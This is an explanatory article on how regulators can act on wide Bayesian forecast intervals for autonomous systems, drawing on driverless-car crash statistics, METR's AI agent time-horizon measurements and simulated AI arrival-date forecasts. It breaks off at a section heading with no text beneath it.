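# Acting on wide-interval Bayesian forecasts in governance decisions about autonomous systems

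## What a wide interval is and when it matters to a decision

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without a person directing each step, such as a driverless car, an autonomous weapon or an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer. Regulators, governments and developers usually have to decide whether to license, release or restrict such a system before anyone has much experience of how it behaves in ordinary use, so they rely on forecasts. A careful forecast gives a range and the probability that the true value falls within it. For autonomous systems, the top of the range is often ten or more times the bottom. For example, the range for a driverless fleet might run from a tenth as many crashes as human drivers cause to more than twice as many.

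Many of these forecasts are Bayesian, meaning the forecaster treats probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. On this view, an unknown quantity can have a probability of lying in some range even though it has a single true value. *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics* (D'Agostini, 1995) defends this view for the measurement of physical quantities. People disagree about how to act on a range that spans a factor of ten. Clarifying what the range means resolves part of the disagreement, and the range's width is a poor guide to whether there is a problem at all.

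### From a prior to an interval

Suppose engineers put a system through 100 independent trials and it never fails. Its failure probability, p, is presumably low, but a clean record of 100 does not make it zero. A Bayesian starts from a prior, the probabilities held before taking the data into account. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally probable. Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising it:

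P(p | data) = P(data | p) × P(p) / P(data)

The posterior is the set of probabilities held after taking the data into account. To compute it, we multiply the prior probability of each possible value of p by the chance of seeing these data if that value were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

The chance of 100 successes in a row is (1 − p)^100. That is 37% if p is 1%, about 5% if p is 3%, and roughly 1 in 38,000 if p is 10%, so the clean record makes high values of p very unlikely. The posterior probability that p exceeds some value x is (1 − x)^101. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives x = 2.9%, so the range from 0 to 2.9% is a 95% credible interval. A credible interval is a range that contains the unknown quantity with a stated probability, given the model, the prior and the data.

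A calculation without a prior gives nearly the same number. The largest p at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance of happening is the solution to (1 − p)^100 = 0.05, which is 2.95%. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) presents both derivations. Both lead to the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound at about 3/n after n trials without the event.

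The range from 0 to 2.95% is a confidence interval, which means something different. It comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, here 95%. That figure describes the procedure and does not automatically apply to any single range it produces. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) shows why with the example of a lost submersible. The craft is ten metres long, with a rescue hatch exactly in the middle, and two bubbles rise from random points along the hull. A range extending 1.46 metres on either side of the midpoint between the bubbles is a 50% confidence interval for the hatch, because over many such accidents half of these ranges would contain it. If the bubbles surface nine metres apart, they must have come from near the two ends, so the hatch is within half a metre of the midpoint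 and the 50% interval is certain to contain it. If they surface half a metre apart, the same procedure captures the hatch only about 31% of the time.

A credible interval avoids the trouble because it is based on the bubbles the rescuers actually saw. It is also what most people think they are reading when they see a confidence interval. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals understand statistical results, and found that they often mistake a confidence interval for a probability statement about the true value. Experience did not reliably prevent this mistake.

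A credible interval depends on the prior, and for rare events the choice of prior can change it greatly. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new contrast agent for radiology. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 1.5 patients per 1,000; the new one has caused none in its first 167. A uniform prior gives a 95% upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk. A prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk is less than five times as high, gives a bound of 0.11%, a sixteenfold difference from the same data. The uniform prior puts half its probability on a reaction rate above 50%, which no radiologist would believe, so it is less neutral than it looks. Serious failures of autonomous systems are also rare events with short records, so estimates of their risk are likely to be similarly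 sensitive to the prior.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

A forecast interval can be wide because the outcome varies by chance, which risk analysts call aleatory uncertainty, or because the forecaster lacks knowledge, which they call epistemic uncertainty. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. Further observations may improve the estimate of how much something varies, but they don't reduce the variation (Kutej and Rass, 2026, *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*).

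The two kinds of uncertainty usually occur together. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind on a building. The gusts are random, while the engineer's statistics about them come from a limited record and improve as the record grows. The paper also considers a structure with an average strength of 50 and an average load of 20, each with a known spread. If the engineer knows those figures exactly, the probability of failure is a single number, 0.27%. If she has to estimate them, that probability is itself uncertain, and she has an interval of possible values for it.

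Whether an uncertainty is epistemic or aleatory depends on who is modelling it. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, suggest calling an uncertainty epistemic when the modeller can see a way to reduce it, with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict a toss better than a guesser, even though a coin toss is the standard example of pure chance. Likewise, a city's statistician may treat a crash on a wet night as chance, while an engineer with the vehicle's logs may trace it to a sensor fault.

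More data does not always narrow an interval, because the model that produced the interval may have understated the uncertainty. In 1994, published figures for the gravitational constant gave a 95% probability that it lay between 6.6709 and 6.6743 (in the usual units). Then, as D'Agostini recounts, three laboratories published new measurements, each with a small stated error. All three fell outside the range, and they disagreed with one another. The new data left physicists less certain because the old interval had been too narrow.

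Sometimes, also, nobody can draw an honest interval. Kutej and Rass treat ignorance as a separate category, for cases where the relevant outcomes or mechanisms are themselves unknown and neither probabilities nor plausible ranges mean much. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, argues that public policy on AI is often in this position, and that more information can settle the facts but not necessarily what is possible or where the decision problem begins and ends. Deep uncertainty is a related term for cases where the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model or the probabilities. Anyone who thinks a decision is of this sort will distrust any interval, however wide.

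### A city and a driverless fleet

The following case is invented, figures included. Traffic in a city now causes 100 serious crashes a year. A company applies for a licence to replace that traffic with a driverless fleet. Forecasters describe the fleet by its rate ratio, the system's rate of harm divided by the rate of what it replaces, so that a value below 1 means safer. Their posterior for the rate ratio is lognormal, with a median of 0.5 and a 90% credible interval of 0.1 to 2.5. (Real forecasts draw on crash records or, for AI agents, on timed tasks; round invented numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow.)

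Lognormal means that the logarithm of the rate ratio follows a bell curve. This suits ratios because halving and doubling are steps of equal size on a log scale, which is also why each end of the interval is a factor of five from the median. The logarithm has a mean of ln 0.5 = −0.69 and a standard deviation of ln 5 / 1.645 = 0.98.

- The mean rate ratio is 0.5 × exp(0.98² / 2) = 0.81. It is well above the median because the unfavourable tail is long. The fleet cannot prevent more than the 100 crashes that now happen, but it could add more than 100.
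- The chance that the fleet is more dangerous than people is 24%. A rate ratio of 1 has a logarithm of 0, which lies 0.71 standard deviations above the centre of the bell curve, and 24% of the curve lies beyond that point.

In crashes per year, then, the median forecast is 50, the mean is 81, and the 90% interval runs from 10 to 250.

Nearly all of that width comes from not knowing the fleet's true rate ratio, which driving would in principle reveal. If the ratio were known to be 0.5, the yearly count would still vary by chance, but in nine years out of ten it would fall between about 38 and 62 (treating crashes as independent events).

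### The break-even point

A break-even point is the value of the forecast quantity at which two options are equally good. If the city cares only about serious crashes, it expects 100 a year if it refuses the licence and 100 times the rate ratio if it grants it, so the break-even point is a rate ratio of 1. The break-even point depends on what the city values, so a forecaster cannot supply it. A city that valued cheaper and easier travel as much as preventing 20 serious crashes a year would have a break-even point of 1.2.

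The forecast is hard to act on because its interval includes values both below and above 1. This difficulty can disappear if the interval lies elsewhere, as a comparison of three lognormal forecasts shows.

| 90% credible interval for the rate ratio | Top divided by bottom | Mean | Chance that the fleet is more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.5 | 25 | 0.81 | 24% |
| 0.02 to 0.5 | 25 | 0.16 | 1% |
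| 0.8 to 1.25 | 1.6 | 1.01 | 50% |

An interval of 0.02 to 0.5 is as wide as the city's in ratio terms, so the forecasters would be just as unsure of the number. But the city would have no reason to mind, because the fleet would halve crashes even at the top of the range. For this decision, paying for research to narrow the interval would waste money.

The interval of 0.8 to 1.25 is narrow and still includes the break-even point, so the city can't tell from it which option is safer. But a mistake there does fairly little harm. At the ends of the interval, wrongly licensing the fleet adds 25 crashes a year, and wrongly refusing it fails to prevent 20. With the interval of 0.1 to 2.5, those figures are 150 and 90. Width is harmful when the interval extends far past the break-even point on both sides.

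### The threshold for yes-or-no events

Many decisions concern a single event that either happens or does not, such as an accident during a trial or a security breach after a release. Suppose a precaution costs C and would fully prevent a loss L. Taking the precaution costs C for certain. Going without it costs L with probability p, an average of p × L. The precaution is therefore cheaper on average when p × L is greater than C, which is to say when

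p > C / L

The arithmetic is the same as for a fair bet. In D'Agostini's account, believing in an event with probability p means being willing to pay p × B for a ticket that returns B if the event happens. A precaution is such a ticket, where the price is C and the return is the loss avoided.

The ratio C/L is the threshold here, as the break-even point is for the fleet, and again the position of the interval matters more than its width. Gray (2024), in *Speculations on Uncertainty and Humane Algorithms*, imagines a medical program that puts a patient's risk of sleep apnoea between 5% and 95%, and concludes that so uninformative an answer should not be used in the decision. That conclusion holds only for some thresholds. The range is useless to a doctor considering a treatment that makes sense only above 30%. But if she is considering a precaution that costs a fiftieth of the harm it prevents,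 the threshold is 2%, the entire range lies above it, and she should go ahead.

When the range does straddle the threshold, the decision depends on which number the decision-maker uses. For the system with 100 clean trials, the probability of failure on the next trial under the uniform prior is the posterior mean, 1/102, or about 1%. The 95% upper bound is 2.9%. If a failure would cost $1 million and a safeguard for that trial costs $20,000, the threshold is 2%, so a decision-maker will buy the safeguard if they use the upper bound but not if they use the mean.

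The upper bound of a range is not always the cautious choice, because that depends on what the number is for. Winkler and colleagues came to the subject through a newborn, the daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. To find the chance that she had the disorder, they needed the test's false-positive rate, but no false positive had yet occurred. The rule of three gives a "conservative" upper bound of 3 in 13,000 for that rate, which puts the chance that she was ill below 2%. Using the posterior mean instead, from a prior that drew on medical experts, puts it at 5.3%. The higher estimate of the error rate made the illness look less likely, which is not the cautious direction when a child may be sick. Winkler and colleagues would rather have analysts report the whole distribution than build caution into the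 inputs.

Even with the whole distribution, the city still has to choose yes, no, or something in between. There are broadly five positions on how it should decide.

1. Act on the expected outcome, weighting every possible rate ratio by its probability.
2. Act on the unfavourable end of the interval, giving the bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would.
3. Choose whatever holds up tolerably well across the range, whichever value proves true.
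4. Start small, and fix triggers in advance: observable results that will start, widen, narrow or stop the rollout.
5. Leave the numbers out, and decide on grounds that do not depend on the forecast.

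## How the forecasts are made and why their intervals are wide

The city's forecast is invented, but real forecasts of autonomous systems often have intervals nearly as wide. Forecasters' methods depend on what they can observe. Once a system is in regular use, they can count the harms it causes. AI agents do too many different things for a single count to mean much, and new versions quickly replace old ones. Evaluators therefore give agents tasks of known difficulty and look for the point where they start to fail. For systems nobody has built yet, forecasters simulate the coming years and record when the system appears.

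### Counting crashes

Serious crashes are rare and mostly independent of one another, so forecasters usually model them with the Poisson distribution. If a fleet has λ serious crashes per million miles, the probability of seeing exactly k of them in m million miles is

P(k | λ) = (λm)^k × e^(−λm) / k!

Nobody knows λ, so a Bayesian needs a prior for it. The convenient choice is a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). The forecaster picks a and b, and the mean is a/b. When we multiply this prior by the probability of the data, the exponents simply add:

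λ^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+m)λ)

The posterior is another gamma distribution, with *a* + *k* in place of *a* and *b* + *m* in place of *b*. The prior therefore works like an imaginary earlier record of *a* crashes in *b* million miles, and updating adds the real record of *k* crashes in *m* million miles. The posterior mean is (*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *m*).

The same algebra explains why the intervals are wide. The posterior's standard deviation, as a fraction of its mean, is 1/√(a + k), which depends on the number of crashes but not on the miles driven. With 4 crashes, real and imaginary together, the standard deviation is half the estimate, and with 100 it is a tenth. Because a safe fleet has few crashes, it takes a very long time to estimate its crash rate precisely.

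In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out just how long. Road crashes in the United States were then killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Let R be the chance of getting through one mile without a death. The chance of getting through n miles is R^n, and a fleet that manages it has demonstrated reliability R with confidence C = 1 − R^n. Solving for n with C at 95% gives

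n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles

The rule of three again gives the distance, about 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover it.

Kalra and Paddock point out that the 95% here is a confidence level. A Bayesian who starts with a = 1 and b close to zero gets the same 275 million miles and can call the 95% a probability. With a = ½, another common choice for letting the data dominate, the requirement falls to 176 million miles.

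Either way, 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. A single death raises it to about 435 million. Passing the test would show only that the fleet's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Estimating the fleet's rate to within 20% would require driving until (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths had occurred, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the rate were close to the human one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

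That was right, and most of the evidence has come from driving after release. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Waymo estimates that its rate of crashes causing serious injury or death is 95% lower than that of human drivers in the same places, which amounts to 55 fewer crashes. Those two figures imply about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

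The exact Poisson method that Waymo uses for its crash rates gives a wide 95% confidence interval around a count of three, from 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing by 58 gives a rate ratio between 0.01 and 0.15, so the top of the interval is about 14 times the bottom. That spread is not much narrower than the one in the city's forecast. But the whole interval lies far below 1, so a regulator can conclude that the fleet has a lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers.

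The gamma update shows how much the answer depends on the prior. If we measure exposure in the crashes that people would have had over the same miles, instead of in miles, λ becomes the rate ratio. A forecaster who expected the fleet to be about as safe as people, and gave that expectation the weight of one crash (a = b = 1), gets a posterior mean of 4/59, or 0.07, with a 95% credible interval of 0.02 to 0.15. A forecaster who gave the same expectation the weight of ten crashes gets 13/68, or 0.19, with an interval of 0.10 to 0.31. The stronger prior nearly triples the estimate, but the estimate stays below 1.

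At RAND's national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the 95% upper bound on the ratio of their death rate to the human rate would be about 1.0. With one death, it would be 1.6. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes motorways, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. Even with no deaths over nearly all of the mileage that RAND asked for, the data would barely rule out that the cars kill as many people as human drivers do. Waymo does not yet publish a separate fatality comparison because it has too few miles to detect a statistically significant difference. At the four million miles a week that Waymo (2026) reported in June, driving the 8.8 billion miles needed for a precise estimate would take more than forty years.

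The same percentage can be based on very different amounts of data. Waymo's table shows 100% fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes in Los Angeles and about two in Atlanta, so zero crashes puts the upper bound on the rate ratio at about 0.3 in Los Angeles and 1.6 in Atlanta. Yet the miles driven in Atlanta through the end of March were already enough for Waymo to show that its cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries of any kind, because human drivers have many more of those than serious crashes.

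Estimating a failure rate by counting failures works worst when each trial is expensive, because few can be run. Suppose an autonomous weapon is test-fired live ten times without a failure. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is then 26%, and no other formula would make that bound much more informative.

Where events are too rare to count, developers use indirect evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A Bayesian could include these results in the prior for the fatality rate, weighted by how accurate the simulator is. Checking that accuracy against road mileage will be slow.

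### Timing AI agents

The best-known measurements of AI agents come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced its central measure, the time horizon. An agent's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It does not measure how long the agent can keep working, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do.

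METR's suite contains 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from a few seconds of human work to about 30 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR (2026) sets out the curve that it fits to the results. With t for the length of the task, it amounts to

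p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Fitting finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The formula gives a 50% chance of success at t = h, so h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the agent should succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

METR computes the interval by resampling its data, in which tasks belong to about 80 families of similar problems. Its code draws a new set of families at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and fits the curve again. The code repeats this many times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the fitted horizons. This is a confidence interval, not a credible interval, and it indicates how much the estimate would have changed if METR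 had written other tasks of the same kind.

Intervals for successive models show what went wrong as agents improved.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 2h 1m | 1h 14m to 3h 21m | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 3h 34m | 1h 57m to 8h | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic), old tasks | 4h 49m | 1h 49m to 20h 25m | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, enlarged task set | 5h 20m | 2h 50m to 12h 9m | 4.3 |
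| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | about 12h | 5.3h to 66h | 12 |

METR was running out of long tasks when it measured Opus 4.5. Estimating the task length at which an agent fails half the time requires a good number of tasks that the agent fails, and Opus 4.5 failed few. Some resamples include hardly any of the hardest tasks, so they contain too few failures to keep the estimate from becoming much longer. This is why the interval extends much further above the estimate than below it. One of the method's main authors at METR wrote of the first Opus 4.5 figure that he had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

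More tasks do help. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The top of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times. (METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks, though, and relied on estimates for the others.)

Opus 4.6 came out in February. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the interval for the model's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that the benchmark was nearly saturated. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval is more than twice the length of any task METR had tested. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current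 tasks.

Extra attempts at the same tasks would not have narrowed the interval much. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. So the 50% in a time horizon mostly reflects uncertainty about which task the agent will get, and much less the variation between attempts at the same task. METR has hundreds of runs per model, but the precision of its estimates depends on the number of distinct tasks, much as the precision of Waymo's depends on the number of crashes and not on miles driven.

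The resampling covers only the choice of tasks and the luck of the attempts. METR also looked at what other reasonable decisions by the analyst would have done to the result for Opus 4.6, then its best performer:

- Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cuts the horizon from 11h 59m to 7h 11m. A handful of AI research problems, on which this model did unusually well, account for almost all of the difference.
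- Other shapes for the success curve lower the horizon by up to 35%.
- Human times are noisy. About 80% of single attempts by professionals fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Correcting for this might cut the horizon by 30%, but anything from no change to 60% is possible.

The logistic curve can also lower a model's estimated horizon when the model does better on short tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model had failed a few trivial tasks, which flattened the curve and moved the 50% point to a longer task length. METR correctly observes that most reasonable alternatives stay inside the published intervals, but an interval that runs from 5 to 66 hours is wide enough to include very different estimates.

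The speed of improvement is easier to measure than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. The intervals for individual models widened by 14%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, as expected, since an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope.

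For a regulator, a huge uncertainty in hours may be a moderate one in calendar time. METR estimated the doubling time for models since 2023 at 131 days. At that pace, an error of a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress, and the whole interval for Opus 4.6, which spans a factor of 12, equals about 16 months. An uncertainty of 16 months makes it hard but not hopeless to plan when to have rules ready for agents that can do a week's work unsupervised. It is a much bigger problem when the regulator must decide whether the agent now up for approval has already reached that level.

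The conversion assumes that equal steps on the scale mean equal progress, but Nguyen and Fithian give reason to doubt that. METR's curve treats difficulty for an AI as a straight-line function of the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a spline, a flexible curve that can bend to fit the data. One of their two models also gives each task its own difficulty, an approach borrowed from item-response theory, which educational testers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. Both models predicted results on held-out task families better than the straight line did on all twelve measures they used.

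The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. The suite's 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models than its 3-minute ones, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both steps are tenfold. For some models with short horizons, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Resampling could not detect this, because METR fitted a straight line to every resample. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship stays straight beyond 30 hours either, where there may be another flat or steep stretch.

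METR has since moved beyond its old suite. AI capabilities relevant to R&D are improving rapidly but also getting harder to measure, according to the full title of its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these tasks, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Longer tasks should narrow the intervals for a while, but somebody has to decide what counts as success on open-ended tasks, which adds a kind of uncertainty that the old pass-or-fail tasks were built to avoid.

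### Simulating an arrival date

Governments also want to know when much more capable systems will arrive, but there are no trials to count for this question. The AI Futures Project, a small group known for *AI 2027* (a scenario of very fast AI progress), forecasts these dates by simulation. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe the August version of its model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One milestone they forecast is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

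The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would need. Nobody can observe this directly, so the forecasters extrapolate something observable to the level they think an Automated Coder would show, then work back to the compute. The three candidates are METR's time horizons, the revenue of AI companies, and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at those companies. The forecasters give each uncertain input a probability distribution based on their own judgement. The computer draws one value from each distribution and simulates progress, with AI speeding up AI research, until the milestone is reached. Repeating this many times produces a range of dates. Each forecaster then decides how much weight to give each of the three approaches.

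The forecasters also published a simplified version with three inputs, which shows where the width comes from. It assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo's central guesses were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

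But the present uplift is in dispute. Anthropic employees asked in April gave estimates that averaged 4. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If the other two guesses stay the same, lowering the present uplift from 4 to 1.04 delays the Automated Coder by two and a half years, from September 2027 to spring 2030.

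Here are the authors' overall forecasts for the Automated Coder from August 2026.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's 80% interval is a little over three years long and Lifland's is more than 43, though they work together, use the same model and have read the same evidence. These are Bayesian probabilities, so they depend on who holds them. The two disagree mostly about the late end, where the data help least. The forecasts are also very sensitive to some inputs. The same author at METR pointed out that changing just one, which sets how quickly successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from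 2028 to 2050.

The forecasts changed less than three months later because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had unusually deep access to the company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI), Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

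*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) combined this with METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, and concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of a figure that high by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

To update, the forecasters kept the model and discarded every simulated run that did not match the new estimate. The original runs are draws from the prior, and by Bayes' theorem the matching runs are draws from the posterior. In the matching runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This milestone comes after the Automated Coder and is the point where a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. The date moved back somewhat when the runs also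 had to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. In August Kokotajlo had put the chance of this milestone before 2029 at 50%; in November all the forecasters expected it in 2027.

How much one report should move a forecast depends partly on where in METR's range the true figure lies, because 1.3 times, the bottom of the range, would be far less surprising than 2 times. Outsiders have trouble judging this because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

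An observation to which a model gave a probability of less than 4% is evidence against the model as well as evidence about the world. Lifland and colleagues discuss several ways in which their model may have gone wrong, without reaching a firm conclusion. Filtering can't fix that kind of fault, because the runs it selects for having the right speed in November 2026 still use the equations that made that speed look so unlikely. The agreement of the simpler extrapolations is somewhat reassuring, though several of them rely on the same few months of data from the same company.

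### What the intervals leave out

Each of these intervals is correct only if its model is, and forecasters rarely widen them to allow for the chance that the model is wrong. For driverless cars, the most obvious gap in the model is software changes. The Poisson calculation assumes a single crash rate, while Waymo pools its miles across many releases. Pooling is reasonable because splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part, but a regulator approving next month's release wants to know how safe that release is. At four million miles a week, a new version would need about three and a half weeks without a serious crash before its own record showed, at 95% confidence, that it was safer than human drivers. Showing the same for deaths would take 69 weeks without one, and Waymo will presumably have replaced the version by then.

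The old record still tells us something about the new release, and the gamma prior lets the forecaster state how much. Suppose the forecaster with a = b = 1 counts ten miles under the old software as one mile under the new. The 3 crashes and the 58 expected ones shrink to 0.3 and 5.8, and the 95% credible interval for the new release runs from about 0.01 to 0.63. Its upper end is around 60 times its lower end, compared with 8 times when the old record is counted in full. The new release still looks safer than human drivers, but the ten-to-one discount is purely a judgement, and the interval changes a great deal with it.

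The same difficulty arises in new surroundings. The cities in Waymo's comparison get little or no snow, and the company has driven too few motorway miles to report on them. The count can also miss crashes. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and lists a crash as unknown if it can't get the report in time. With only three confirmed cases, two more would raise the top of the interval from 0.15 to 0.20. Human drivers probably leave more crashes unreported than Waymo does, which would instead make Waymo look less safe by comparison.

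The gap between test results and real-world performance is much larger for AI agents. METR found that horizons on visual computer tasks, such as operating a program by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about AI in their own research work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is a commentator arguing for a position, and the companies may define a task differently from METR. Even so, a gap of that size exceeds the full width of METR's widest interval, and resampling METR's tasks could not reveal it.

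The simulated dates also leave out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown, which matters even more to a government. The August forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, and the November ones assume that nobody deliberately slows down. A minister deciding whether to slow AI development therefore can't read them as predictions of what will happen, because they cover only the case in which she decides not to.

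## How intervals are reported and how officials read them

The minister usually sees a forecast as a sentence in a briefing or a chart on a slide, without the simulated runs or crash counts behind it. Whoever prepared it had to leave out most of the forecast, and what they left out depends largely on the format.

### One forecast in six formats

| Format | The city's forecast in that format | What a reader can't tell from it |
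|---|---|---|
| Single number | Rate ratio of 0.5 | How wrong the number could be, and what kind of average it is |
| Range | 0.1 to 2.5 | Which part of the range is most probable |
| Median with a range | 0.5 (0.1 to 2.5) | How bad the outcomes beyond the range are |
| Full curve | A graph of the posterior | Whether the model behind the curve is right |
| Chance of crossing a threshold | 24% chance of being more dangerous than people | How much more dangerous |
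| Verbal scale | "Likely" to be safer than people | The probability, except within a broad band |

A single number can mislead even when everyone agrees on the forecast. The fleet's median rate ratio is 0.5 and its mean is 0.81. The mode, where the curve is highest, is 0.5 × exp(−0.98²) = 0.19. From this same forecast, the company could correctly announce that its fleet will "most likely" prevent 81 of the city's 100 serious crashes a year, and a critic could correctly answer that the expected number prevented is only 19.

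Readers who see only a range may assume that every value in it is equally likely. For a range of 0.1 to 2.5, that assumption gives a midpoint of 1.3 and a chance of more than 60% that the fleet is more dangerous than people. The forecasters put that chance at 24%. Reporting the median as well prevents this mistake but gives readers little information about the tail. The 5% of outcomes above 2.5 have an average rate ratio of about 4.1 and account for 20 of the 81 crashes in the mean forecast.

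A full curve shows all of this, but readers need to check the axis. The city's curve peaks at 0.19 on a linear axis and at 0.5 on a logarithmic one.

The chance of crossing a threshold is the easiest figure to use in a decision, but it doesn't measure the size of the harm. A much narrower forecast, with a median of 0.91 and a 90% interval of 0.73 to 1.14, gives the same 24% chance that the fleet is more dangerous as the city's forecast does. At the top of the narrower interval, the fleet would add 14 crashes a year, compared with 150 at the top of the city's. The chance also depends on the threshold. If the break-even point were 1.2 instead of 1, the chance of exceeding it under the city's forecast would fall to 19%.

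Verbal scales lose the most information. On the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The word fits the fleet's 76% chance of being safer, but it would also fit 67% or 99%. An official who reads "likely safer" therefore can't tell whether the chance of a more dangerous fleet is about one in three or one in a hundred.

### A cropped chart and a dated story

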